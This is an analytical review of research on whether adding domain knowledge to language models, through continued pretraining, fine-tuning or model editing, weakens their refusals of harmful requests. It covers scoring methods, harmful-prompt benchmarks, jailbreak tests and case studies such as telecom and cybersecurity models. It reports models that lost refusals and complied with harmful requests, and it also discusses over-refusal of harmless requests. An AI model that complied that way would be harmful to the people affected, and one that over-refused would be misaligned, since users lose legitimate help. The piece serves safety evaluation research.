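# Does adding knowledge to a language model weaken its refusals? Continued pretraining and model editing

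## What do knowledge injection and refusal mean, and how is lost refusal measured?

A large language model begins as a base model, which its developers train on a vast amount of text only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given the first line of a bomb-making manual, a base model tends to continue the manual. Developers then train the base model on instructions and conversations so that people can talk to it. This produces a chat model, which many papers call an instruct model.

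Safety training is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. According to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the two most common techniques for shaping a model's behaviour are instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's judgements of its answers. The examples can include refusal data, which pair a harmful request with a refusal.

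A refusal, in the narrow sense, is an answer that declines the request and supplies nothing that would help with it. Researchers usually use a slightly wider definition. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, accept either a refusal or "a safe and constructive answer". If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, advice on calling a locksmith would therefore be as acceptable as a flat no.

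### Ways of adding knowledge

A finished model knows nothing about events after its training data ends, and it may know little about specialist fields. Knowledge injection is the general name for repairing this. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, define it through a test. Take a model $M$, a set $Q$ of $N$ multiple-choice questions, and a body of relevant text $B_Q$. The model's knowledge score is the share of questions it gets right:

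$$L_{M,Q} = \frac{\#\{q_n : M(q_n) = c_n\}}{N}$$

where $c_n$ is the correct answer to question $q_n$. Injection is then any transformation $F$ that yields a new model $M' = F(M, B_Q)$ with $L_{M',Q} > L_{M,Q}$. The condition concerns $Q$ and nothing else. An injection that doubles the score on anatomy questions and wipes out every refusal is, on this definition, a complete success.

Four routes matter here.

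- **Continued pretraining** trains the model on raw, unlabelled text, such as medical papers or technical standards.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains it on pairs of prompts and desired answers.
- **Locate-and-edit** methods skip general retraining. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (the Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris), find the layers that store it, and compute a change to those layers' weights so that a new object comes out.
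- **Retrieval** leaves the weights alone: a search system finds relevant documents when the user asks a question and puts them into the prompt.

Developers who train the model can update all of its weights or freeze them and train a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank addition to the weights. The survey *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2025) compares the trade-offs of different ways to add knowledge. Supplying text at question time requires no retraining, but it slows the answer and depends on the quality of the search. Storing knowledge in the weights doesn't slow the answer, but the knowledge becomes outdated, and training risks catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material damages older abilities such as refusal.

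### Raw text and question-answer pairs

Continued pretraining resumes the base model's original task on new text. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{raw}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<t}$ for everything before token $x_t$. Supervised fine-tuning on a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ uses

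$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

*SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), a study of models for telecommunications, illustrates the difference with the 5G radio standard's two main frequency ranges. A standards document might say "5G radio uses two frequency ranges, FR1 and FR2." Continued pretraining computes a loss on every word of that sentence, including "radio" after "5G" and "uses" after "5G radio". As a training pair, the same fact becomes a user's question about which bands the standard defines, followed by an answer that names them. The loss is computed only on the answer, and the question serves as context. The pair is also laid out as a conversation, unlike the document.

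Neither formula has a term for harmful requests, so any change in refusal is a side effect. The side effects may differ, since question-answer pairs train the model to answer and never to decline, while raw text trains it to do neither. The formulas do not determine which is worse for refusal. The two methods are also sometimes combined. The experiments in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) mix 64 question-answer pairs into continued pretraining so that the model does not forget the question-answer format.

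### Before or after safety training

Developers can continue pretraining a base model and do the instruction and safety training afterwards, or they can train a finished chat model on raw text. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares the two orders and advises against the second, because the model loses its ability to follow instructions. The paper also describes how developers who start from the base model can avoid new instruction tuning. They subtract the original base model's weights from those of its chat version and add the difference to the updated base model. These findings concern instruction following, and refusal may or may not behave the same way.

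Whether refusals can be "lost" depends on when the knowledge is added. A chat model trained further on raw text can lose refusals it already had, whereas a base model has none yet, and its final behavior depends heavily on what the later training contains. The two published telecom models that Djuhera and colleagues examine were given new knowledge as base models, then trained on instruction data with no explicit safety examples. Editing studies normally start from chat models that already refuse. For instance, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, edit three chat models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

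### How researchers score the answers

Nearly all studies use the same basic procedure, which is to send the model a list of harmful requests and judge each answer. The refusal rate is the share of answers that are refusals. The harmful-compliance rate is the share that are unsafe, and papers report it as "attack success rate" or "harmfulness score" even when there is no attack. A graded harm score rates how harmful each answer is, usually from 1 to 5.

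Much of the later literature uses the grading method of Qi and colleagues, who give GPT-4 the developer's usage policy, the request, the answer and a rubric, and ask it to reason before it scores the answer from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the model declined or steered the conversation somewhere acceptable, and a 2 means that it gave a warning or harmless generalities. A 3 means that the answer engages with the request without due caution but is not glaringly inappropriate. A 4 means that the answer contains plainly prohibited content, and a 5 means that it fulfils the request completely.

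Papers differ on which scores on that scale count as harmful. Qi and colleagues count only a 5, as do Lyu and colleagues, while *DataShield* (2026) counts a 4 or a 5. Suppose ten answers score 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The harmful-compliance rate is 10% by the stricter count and 30% by the looser one, so comparing rates across papers without checking the cut-off can easily mislead. The average harm score is 2.3, and the refusal rate is 50% if only a 1 counts as a refusal. The refusal and harmful-compliance rates do not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful.

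The simplest judge is a keyword search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but it can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. Qi and colleagues describe an answer that explained how to smuggle illegal substances onto a flight, which the search counted as a refusal because the answer contained the word "illegal". They also describe an article on vaccines and autism that correctly reported no link, which the search marked as harmful because the article contained no apology. Answers that refuse and then comply are another problem. Wang and colleagues give an example from an edited model, which says it cannot help with illegal activity, then writes "However" and explains how to build a fake identity.

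Most studies now use another language model as the judge. Djuhera and colleagues use Llama-Guard-3, a model built to classify content as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues use a trained classifier for the harmful-compliance rate and GPT-5 for the graded score, and they checked GPT-5's scores against those of three people on 100 harmful queries. The average scores from GPT-5 and the people were mostly within half a point of each other. However, GPT-5 rated the editing method NSE slightly safer than the method MEMIT, while two of the three people rated MEMIT safer, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence. Human judges also disagree with each other. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that its annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe about 82% of the time.

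The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds the user's request, also affects the score. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama 2-Chat, Meta's chat model, before any fine-tuning. With the same weights, it complied with 16.25% of 400 harmful requests when the template left out the model's usual chat markers, and with none of them when the template included Meta's recommended safety prompt. A before-and-after comparison is therefore meaningful only if the template, judge and requests all stay the same.

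### The test prompts

Three collections recur in this literature.

| Collection | Contents | How its makers chose the requests |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI (also "HexPhi") | 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories | From the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit |
| DirectHarm4 (also "DirectHarm") | 400 requests: malware, drugs, phishing, disinformation | From categories where fine-tuned models failed most |
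| BeaverTails | 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs on 16,851 prompts, 14 harm categories | From earlier red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad answers |

HEx-PHI comes from Qi and colleagues, DirectHarm4 from Lyu and colleagues, and BeaverTails from Ji and colleagues. The requests in DirectHarm4 are direct and use no tricks, so a well-trained chat model should refuse them easily. Lyu and colleagues built it because an older set, AdvBench, missed damage that they could see when they checked by hand. After they fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics, using one template throughout, the model complied with 0.26% of AdvBench requests and 11% of DirectHarm4 requests. Because of its choice of categories, DirectHarm4 is sensitive to lost refusal but gives a poor estimate of how often a model misbehaves in general. BeaverTails serves more as a source of prompts than as a fixed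 test. Wang and colleagues took their harmful instructions from it, though they do not state how many prompts they used to calculate their main rates.

Older safety evaluations often report toxicity or truthfulness, but neither can substitute for a measure of refusal. Toxicity tools detect insults, threats and explicit language, so they can miss harmful text that is polite, such as a phishing email. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, their GPT-4 judge gave 91.8% of its answers the worst score, while Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, flagged only 1.8% of them. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, tests whether a model's answers are true, but a true answer can still be harmful, such as a correct recipe for methamphetamine. Ji and colleagues use the same example to explain why they rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because a detailed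 recipe is both helpful and extremely harmful.

### Four outcomes that look alike

If a model complies with 40% of harmful requests after gaining new knowledge, it may have lost its refusals. Showing this requires the compliance rate of the same chat model before the update, measured under the same conditions, and evidence that its general abilities survived. Even then, "lost" describes only the model's behaviour. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Researchers need to measure internal activations to tell whether a model no longer recognises harm or recognises it and complies anyway, because the answers may be the same in both cases.

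The same 40% could come from a model that never learned to refuse. This is a risk with base-first models. Comparing one with the official chat version of the same base model can't isolate the effect of the new text, because the chat version also received safety training. A control that can isolate it applies the same instruction tuning to the original base model without training it on the raw text. If the control complies just as often, the new knowledge did not cause the compliance.

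Model collapse, a general breakdown of ability, can raise or lower the measured rate of harmful compliance. Wang and colleagues edited Qwen3-4B with a method called AlphaEdit, using a mixture of harmless facts and harmful instructions. When they raised the harmful share from 20% to 50%, the harmful-compliance rate fell from 53.6% to 31.0%. They attributed this to the damaged model drifting towards vague "safe" answers, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen to 0.35, where guessing gives 0.25. The explanation is plausible but not quite complete, because the average harm score from GPT-5 barely changed (3.41 to 3.36), and vague, harmless answers should have lowered it. Whatever the cause, the lower compliance rate is not evidence that the model's refusals recovered.

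Detecting a collapse requires a general test such as MMLU and a look at the model's actual answers, because the edit success rate can stay high. Wang and colleagues report that in a separate run with only harmless facts, the same model collapsed at 3,500 edits, while its edit success rate was 86.5%, the same as at 3,000. That rate measures only whether the new fact has become more probable than the old one, which can be true even when the model no longer writes sensible text.

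A low harmful-compliance rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses every request scores zero. To catch this, researchers have to send harmless requests as well, preferably some that sound alarming (how to kill a process on a computer, say), and count the refusals. Djuhera and colleagues report accuracy on telecom questions, and Wang and colleagues report general-ability tests, so either study would detect a model that refused everything. Neither reports a refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model that had become too cautious about those could be mistaken for a safe one.

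## What happens to a chat model's safe behaviour when it is trained further on raw text?

Li and Lee (2024) ran an early direct test in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*. They took Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and continued pretraining it on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, stayed at 3e-5. Each step used about 4 million tokens, so the run took only about 250 steps. Li and Lee describe no replay, the practice of mixing some of the old chat or safety examples into the new text.

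Li and Lee ran the same tests on the original base model, which gives a rough idea of how far the chat model reverted towards its behaviour before safety training.

| Test | Prompts | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after the Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers (ToxiGen) | English | 20.30% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Toxic answers (ToxiGen) | Chinese | 24.80% | 0.22% | 5.74% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
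| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
| Sentiment (BOLD) | English | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment (BOLD) | Chinese | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

ToxiGen is a set of machine-written statements, some hateful and some harmless, about 13 minority groups. Li and Lee used the statements as prompts, translated any Chinese answers into English, and ran a toxicity classifier on the answers. Toxic answers to Chinese prompts became 26 times as common, an increase that covers a bit over a fifth of the gap between the chat model's rate and the base model's. The rate of toxic answers to English prompts barely changed.

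Truthfulness fell more in English than in Chinese. The TruthfulQA score here is the share of probability that the model gives to the true answers among those offered. The chat model had beaten the base model by 5.6 points in English and 3.8 in Chinese, and further training removed 4.4 and 1.2 of those points, respectively. The other test showed the damage in Chinese, which is evidence against the idea that everything safety training added fades at the same rate.

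The BOLD result is the hardest to interpret. Its prompts are the openings of Wikipedia texts about people of various races, genders, religions, politics and professions, and an automatic tool scores how positive the continuations sound. The continuations became less positive in both languages, but a biography can sound more neutral without being less safe.

Li and Lee sent the model no harmful requests, so their tests don't show whether it would still refuse to explain how to build a weapon. They warn that continued pretraining can compromise safety alignment, and their results for toxic text in Chinese support that. Toxicity in English stayed flat, but that is only weak evidence that the model still refuses, because toxicity scorers can miss lost refusals almost entirely, as Qi and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

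### The model also changed language

The Chinese toxicity figure rose from 0.22% to 5.74%, but the comparison is complicated because the model also switched from replying mostly in English to replying mostly in Chinese. Before the extra training, the chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English. Afterwards, it answered 83.5% of them in Chinese. Li and Lee measured these shares on 2,000 sentences from TED talks, so the shares may differ on the ToxiGen prompts.

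This has two possible explanations. The new text may have weakened the model's safe behaviour in Chinese. Or the model may never have behaved very safely in Chinese, which was hidden while it kept switching to English. The second explanation fits the unchanged English score fairly well. A Chinese-speaking user gets more toxic answers either way, but only in the first case did the new training remove safe behaviour.

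The retrained model's Chinese answers were also repetitive. Li and Lee measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences that duplicate an earlier one. For Chinese prompts, this share rose from 0.10 to 0.55, although the training corpus scored only 0.14. Asked about Mexico City, the model repeatedly wrote that the city is historic and culturally rich. The exam scores did not reflect this problem. MMLU rose from 46.6 to 49.1, and the scores on three other multiple-choice tests moved by less than two points. The model had not collapsed in general, but its open-ended Chinese was partly broken, and it's unclear whether repetition raises or lowers a toxicity score.

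### Are adapters gentler?

Li and Lee repeated the training in ten restricted forms to see whether any prevented the forgetting. In two they froze the first or the last ten layers. In another four they either froze one type of module or trained only that type. The types were attention modules, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward modules, which process each token's vector separately. The other four used two adapters, LoRA and (IA)³, each at the original learning rate and at one ten times higher. LoRA was applied to two of the attention matrices in each layer, while (IA)³ only rescales some of the model's internal activations with learned multipliers.

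| What was trained | Share of weights | Chinese prompts answered in Chinese | Toxic answers to Chinese prompts | TruthfulQA, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chat model) | 0% | 0.95% | 0.22% | 44.6 |
| Everything | 100% | 83.50% | 5.74% | 40.2 |
| All but the first 10 layers | 70% | 89.20% | 7.12% | 41.7 |
| All but the last 10 layers | 70% | 76.25% | 4.69% | 40.4 |
| All but attention | 68% | 58.50% | 3.15% | 41.6 |
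| Within layers, attention only | 32% | 61.95% | 3.27% | 40.8 |
| All but feed-forward | 36% | 63.80% | 3.31% | 40.9 |
| Within layers, feed-forward only | 64% | 58.60% | 3.39% | 41.3 |
| LoRA, 3e-5 | 0.06% | 28.85% | 0.79% | 43.6 |
| LoRA, 3e-4 | 0.06% | 90.85% | 7.97% | 42.5 |
| (IA)³, 3e-5 | 0.009% | 1.10% | 0.17% | 44.2 |
| (IA)³, 3e-4 | 0.009% | 4.05% | 0.11% | 43.0 |

The adapters kept toxicity low mostly when they taught the model little Chinese. With LoRA at the original learning rate, toxicity was 0.79%, about a seventh of the figure for full training, but the model answered Chinese prompts in Chinese only 29% of the time. At the higher rate, LoRA raised that share to 91%, but toxicity was 7.97%, the highest in the table, even though the adapter adds only 0.06% as many weights as the model already has. (IA)³ kept toxicity low at both rates but taught the model almost no Chinese.

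The toxicity and Chinese-answer columns rise together almost row by row, but a rough check suggests that the language switch doesn't explain all of the rise in toxicity. If Chinese answers were equally toxic in every variant, dividing the toxicity column by the Chinese-answer column would give about the same number each time. It gives 2.7% for the slow LoRA run, between 5% and 6% for the four module variants, 6.9% for full training and 8.8% for the fast LoRA run. The variants that changed most seem to have answered in Chinese more often and to have written more toxic answers when they did. The two columns come from different prompts, so this is only suggestive.

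The retrained models showed hardly any new knowledge when Li and Lee tested them in Chinese. On C-eval-tw, a translated exam, the original chat model scored 32.9 and the retrained models scored between 31.8 and 33.8, with the slow LoRA run highest. Li and Lee call the differences subtle. Toxicity tracked the models' habit of writing Chinese. A developer who wants to add facts in English is in a different position, and a slow adapter might serve that purpose with fewer side effects. We see a small hint of this in the last column, where even the fast LoRA run kept more of its English truthfulness than full training did (42.5 against 40.2), though it also gained less on MMLU (0.8 points against 2.5).

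### Tests with harmful requests

Much of the work on how models lose their refusals studies supervised fine-tuning. For example, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) measures the damage after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels and code. There are fewer measurements of continued pretraining, and the two that come closest to it both have a serious complication.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) report the larger effect in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a study of whether values last longer if a model is trained on them from the start of pretraining. They pretrained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, inserting short moral reflections into the documents for some versions but not others. All versions then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them built on safety prompts. To test what would survive further training,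 they trained each finished model on 60,000 samples from ChemPile Education, a chemistry dataset.

Before the chemistry training, the models complied with about 2% of the requests in JBB-direct, a test based on the JailbreakBench collection. Afterwards they complied with between 20% and 60%, depending on the version. The versions trained on the reflections from the start had no clear advantage. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training into the chemistry training, every version ended with a compliance rate of about 2%.

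That is a large loss of refusal from harmless material, but it is less certain how far this result applies to raw text. The linked dataset is called "chempile-instruction", so the samples may have been questions and answers rather than plain prose. If so, the result is evidence about supervised fine-tuning. The retrained models were also unable to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter unless the researchers started the answer for them. The models are small, and their safety training was a single supervised stage, so a commercial chat model might keep more of its refusals.

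The scoring makes the figures look higher than those in most other papers, too. In their jailbreak tests, Minder and colleagues sample five answers to each request and count a success if any one of them is harmful. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ each time, independently. Its score is then

$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

and a score of 60% needs a $p$ of only about 17%, while 20% needs about 4%. Real requests differ in difficulty, which would push the single-answer rates somewhat above those values. The 2% starting point comes from the same test, so the rise is real, but nobody should set these percentages beside single-answer rates.

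The other case certainly used raw text, and the model is a realistic product. In *Primus*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built a cybersecurity model at the security company Trend Micro, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model. They could have started from the base version, as Cisco did with Foundation-Sec-8B, according to *RedSage* (2026). They trained the model on two passes through 0.19 billion tokens of curated security material and 2.57 billion tokens that a classifier had picked out of a web crawl. They knew that general text can reduce forgetting, but they preferred to keep security material in the majority.

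The combined score on seven security benchmarks rose by 15.88%. But Yu and colleagues write that the model now tended to complete text rather than follow instructions, the same damage that *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* warns about. To repair this, they first fine-tuned the model on 835 examples of security tasks and general conversation, which brought its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, to 7.91, against 8.35 for the original Llama. They then merged the fine-tuned model with the original Llama in a ratio of 75 to 25, which raised the score to 8.29.

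They tested this merged model's safety with Garak, a toolkit that sends jailbreaks, injected instructions and other hostile inputs, and reported "no significant differences compared to Llama". The numbers on the *Primus* page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, differ more than that phrase suggests.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Merged Primus model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks by role-play ("dan") | 28.98% | 41.70% |
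| Malware generation | 14.34% | 29.00% |
| Toxicity prompts | 90.03% | 85.40% |
| XSTest (excessive refusal) | 93.20% | 83.20% |

These scores are more likely pass rates than failure rates. On that reading, the merged model resisted jailbreaks and malware requests more often than the original Llama did, and did slightly worse on toxicity. If they were failure rates, the merged model would have complied with malware requests twice as often as Llama. But Llama itself would have failed 90% of the toxicity prompts and every "encoding" jailbreak, where both models score 100%, which is hard to believe of a chat model. The XSTest score would also fit the pass-rate reading if it is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answers, because a more cautious model would answer fewer of them.

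Primus probably shows that a chat model can be trained on billions of tokens of security text and still be about as safe as before, once it has had new instruction training and been merged with the original model. It can't show what the raw text did by itself, because either of those later steps could have restored refusals that the security text had removed. Isolating the effect of the raw text would require testing the model from before those steps.

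Neither of these cases involves medicine or finance, and only one of the three experiments, Li and Lee's, adds a language. Together, the three can't establish how the damage depends on the field.

### Less forgetting in ordinary pipelines

A broader study gives some reason to expect mild effects. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (ICLR 2026), Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage of training. They argue that average scores hide forgetting, because a model can forget one fact and learn another while its average stays the same. Their measure $F$ is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and wrongly after it.

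Some of those changes are only lucky guesses that ran out. On questions with $k$ options, a model that guesses is wrong $k-1$ times for every time it is right, so if its accuracy is $\bar a$, about $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of its answers are lucky. Harmon and colleagues subtract the changes that luck alone would produce:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

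For a model that scores 60% both before and after on four-option questions, the correction is about 5 percentage points.

Harmon and colleagues studied continued pretraining in Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba's Qwen team made by training its general base models further on code and on mathematics. The coding models, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, forgot between 6.4% and 8.0% of the questions, which the researchers class as low (below 10%). The mathematics model forgot 12.9%, which they class as moderate (10% to 20%). They conclude that current pipelines avoid much of the heavy forgetting seen in earlier experiments. Their literature table rates the forgetting Li and Lee found as "High".

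The two studies disagree less than that rating implies. Li and Lee also found that knowledge stayed mostly intact, but output format, truthfulness and toxicity got worse. Harmon and colleagues did not test toxicity, and they started with base models, which had no trained refusals to lose.

Their results also depended on how they prompted the models. When they asked the coding models a plain question in a chat template, forgetting looked severe, partly because a model would answer a question about a president and then carry on into code. Most of the forgetting disappeared when they put a few worked examples before the question. This is a fair correction when measuring knowledge, since the fact was still there. But refusal depends on what the model does by default. Someone asking for malware won't begin with examples of a model refusing, so refusals that worked examples could restore would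 still be lost in ordinary use.

The study uses its "Safety/Truth" category only when comparing two instruction-tuned models, because worked examples would bias a base model's answers. No figure for continued pretraining includes it. The nearest results come from instruct models trained further on worked reasoning. Two models trained on code reasoning, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, forgot 14.2% and 12.3% of the questions in this category, while two 32-billion-parameter models trained on the small LIMO dataset forgot less than 3%. The questions are multiple-choice and do not test refusal. They come from TruthfulQA, a safety benchmark called SaladBench, and MMLU tests on subjects such as business ethics and jurisprudence.

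## Do domain models comply with harmful requests because continued pretraining removed refusal?

Two telecommunications models, Llama-3-8B-Tele-it and Gemma-2B-Tele-it, comply with most of the harmful requests researchers have sent them. Their developers continued pretraining on telecom text, then trained them to follow instructions. Djuhera and colleagues compared their harmful-compliance rates with those of ordinary chat models.

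| Test | Ordinary Llama | Telecom Llama | Ordinary Gemma | Telecom Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4 | 12.2% | 78.2% | 6.8% | 77.7% |
| HEx-PHI | 6.9% | 73.0% | 3.0% | 88.5% |
| TeleHarm | 6.5% | 43.8% | 5.5% | 50.0% |

TeleHarm is the paper's own set of 125 harmful prompts about communication networks. Domain experts curated the prompts in five categories: the radio layer, authentication, the core network, the operator's infrastructure and support systems, and privacy and social engineering. With so few prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the gap between the two telecom models on this test is weak evidence of a real difference.

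The judge was Llama-Guard-3-8B, which *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes as a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on a standard list of hazards, including crimes, defamation and privacy violations. Most of the telecom Llama's unsafe answers on TeleHarm fell under non-violent crime. Both telecom models also answered a request for a short list of ways to destroy a public base station.

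When Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned finished chat models on telecom questions and answers, the DirectHarm4 rate rose by 6 to 32 points, compared with the gaps of 66 and 71 points in the table.

Djuhera and colleagues call this result "severe safety degradation", which implies that the models were safer before they were trained on telecom text. But in their abstract, they attribute it mainly to the lack of safety examples in the later instruction tuning. A developer would respond differently to these two explanations. The telecom text is itself a hazard if it destroys refusal, but if nobody taught the models to refuse, training on almost any harmless text before the instruction tuning could have had much the same result.

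### Where the telecom models started

Maatouk, Ampudia and colleagues (2024), in *Tele-LLMs*, built the two models from the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2B, which had not gone through Meta's and Google's safety training. They updated all the weights over two passes through about 2.7 billion tokens of telecom text from research papers, standards, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and added 5% general text to limit forgetting. MMLU scores barely moved for Llama (62.1% to 61.6%) and rose slightly for Gemma (32.9% to 35.0%), so the telecom text did not cause a collapse in general ability.

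They then trained the models on about 200,000 instruction examples from two public collections, Alpaca and Open-Instruct. Hugging Face's *Gemma-2B-Tele-it Model Card* lists the same two collections. Djuhera and colleagues mention only Open-Instruct, which they say contains no explicit safety examples.

So the telecom text can't have removed Meta's or Google's safety training, because the models never had it. At most, it removed any tendency to refuse that the base models had picked up during pretraining. Djuhera and colleagues do define continued pretraining as further training of a base model, but their before-and-after presentation makes this easy to miss.

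The paper also doesn't define its "before" column, labeled "Original", although a chart elsewhere in the paper names Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the safe counterpart of the telecom Llama. The harm rates in that column look like a chat model's, but the telecom accuracies, 24.3% for Llama and 13.4% for Gemma, are closer to a base model's. On their own telecom questions, Maatouk and colleagues report 24.6% and 13.6% for the base models, and 30.7% and 19.8% for the ordinary chat models. The scores after training agree almost exactly across the two papers (34.5% for Llama and 27.8% for Gemma). The "Original" column therefore probably combines a base model's accuracy with a chat model's harm rate. If so, the gain in knowledge and the rise in harm are measured from different models.

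The prompt format may also have differed. Maatouk and colleagues trained their chat versions with only a line break between the request and the answer, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct expects Meta's chat markers. Djuhera and colleagues do not state which template they used in the safety tests. Lyu and colleagues' results on Llama 2-Chat suggest a format difference could matter, though probably not enough to explain gaps of 66 and 71 points.

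### The missing control

The ordinary and telecom models differ in two ways, so a full experiment would need four models. Here are those four, with the HEx-PHI rates for Llama.

| | Alpaca and Open-Instruct | Meta's own post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Without telecom text | Not measured | 6.9% |
| With telecom text | 73.0% | Not measured |

The published comparison runs diagonally across the table. Let $H(\text{text}, \text{tuning})$ be the harmful-compliance rate for a given combination. The measured gap then splits into two parts:

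$$H(\text{telecom}, \text{open}) - H(\text{none}, \text{Meta}) = \underbrace{H(\text{telecom}, \text{open}) - H(\text{none}, \text{open})}_{\text{effect of the telecom text}} + \underbrace{H(\text{none}, \text{open}) - H(\text{none}, \text{Meta})}_{\text{effect of the different tuning}}$$

The left side is 66.1 points. Both terms on the right contain $H(\text{none}, \text{open})$, the missing control in the table's top left cell, so nobody can divide the 66.1 points between them without measuring it. The first term could be negative if the telecom text made the model slightly less likely to answer.

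The control would take little compute to build, since it needs one pass over 200,000 examples and no continued pretraining. Both models would have to be instruction-tuned on exactly the same examples, because a few stray refusals in only one instruction set could distort the comparison. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that harmfulness began to fall when only 100 safety examples were added to 20,000 general ones, and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000.

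The other empty cell is harder to fill because outsiders don't have Meta's post-training data. Gemma-2B-it, Google's finished chat model, offers a partial substitute. Maatouk and colleagues also continued its pretraining on the telecom text, but they published only its telecom accuracy, which fell from 19.8% to 18.1%. A safety test of the resulting model, before any new instruction tuning, would show directly whether telecom text weakens refusals that a model already has.

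### How often would the control comply?

Other experiments give a rough idea of the missing number. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) made a chat model with no safety training by tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations from the UltraChat collection. They built a second version with about 7,700 safety examples mixed in, pairing harmful prompts from BeaverTails with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers.

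*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) addresses the same question by removing refusals from instruction data. It applied a keyword filter to Tulu2Mix, a general instruction set that contains some refusals, and tuned Llama-2-7B's base model separately on the original and filtered sets. It then tested both tuned models on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests with its own classifier.

The third estimate comes from models with no instruction tuning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent the HEx-PHI requests to base models and used GPT-4 to judge the responses.

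| Base model | Training without safety data | Harm rate | Comparison model | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | UltraChat | 63.3% | UltraChat and safety examples | 3.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Tulu2Mix, refusals removed | 59.1% | Tulu2Mix, refusals left in | 20.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 68.6% | Official chat model | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | None | 85.4% | Official chat model | 2.1% |

These models saw no extra telecom text, yet their rates without safety data are close to those of the telecom models. If the control for the telecom Llama scored 60% on HEx-PHI, the different tuning would account for 53 of the 66 points and the telecom text for 13. If the control scored 70%, the text would account for only 3. The Gemma figures also suggest that the text has little effect, since the telecom Gemma's 88.5% is only 3.1 points above the untuned Gemma-7B's 85.4%, although the two models differ in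 size and were scored by different judges.

This is only a rough guide, because harm rates don't transfer well between tests. The model trained on Tulu2Mix without refusals complied with 59.1% of HarmBench requests but refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in XSTest, almost as many as the version trained with refusals (83.0%). In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a Qwen3-8B base model tuned only on safety data had harm rates ranging from 0.7% to 52.7% across nine tests. An estimate that mixes test sets could easily be wrong by more than the effect we are looking for.

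The control might also score well below 60%, because newer base models already refuse some harmful requests. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), researchers sent 200 such requests to base models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B refused 47.5% of them and Ministral-3-8B refused 29.5%, while their chat versions refused 96.0% and 85.5%. The Qwen base model refused 97.5%. The researchers suggest that developers now filter pretraining data for safety or add safety examples to it.

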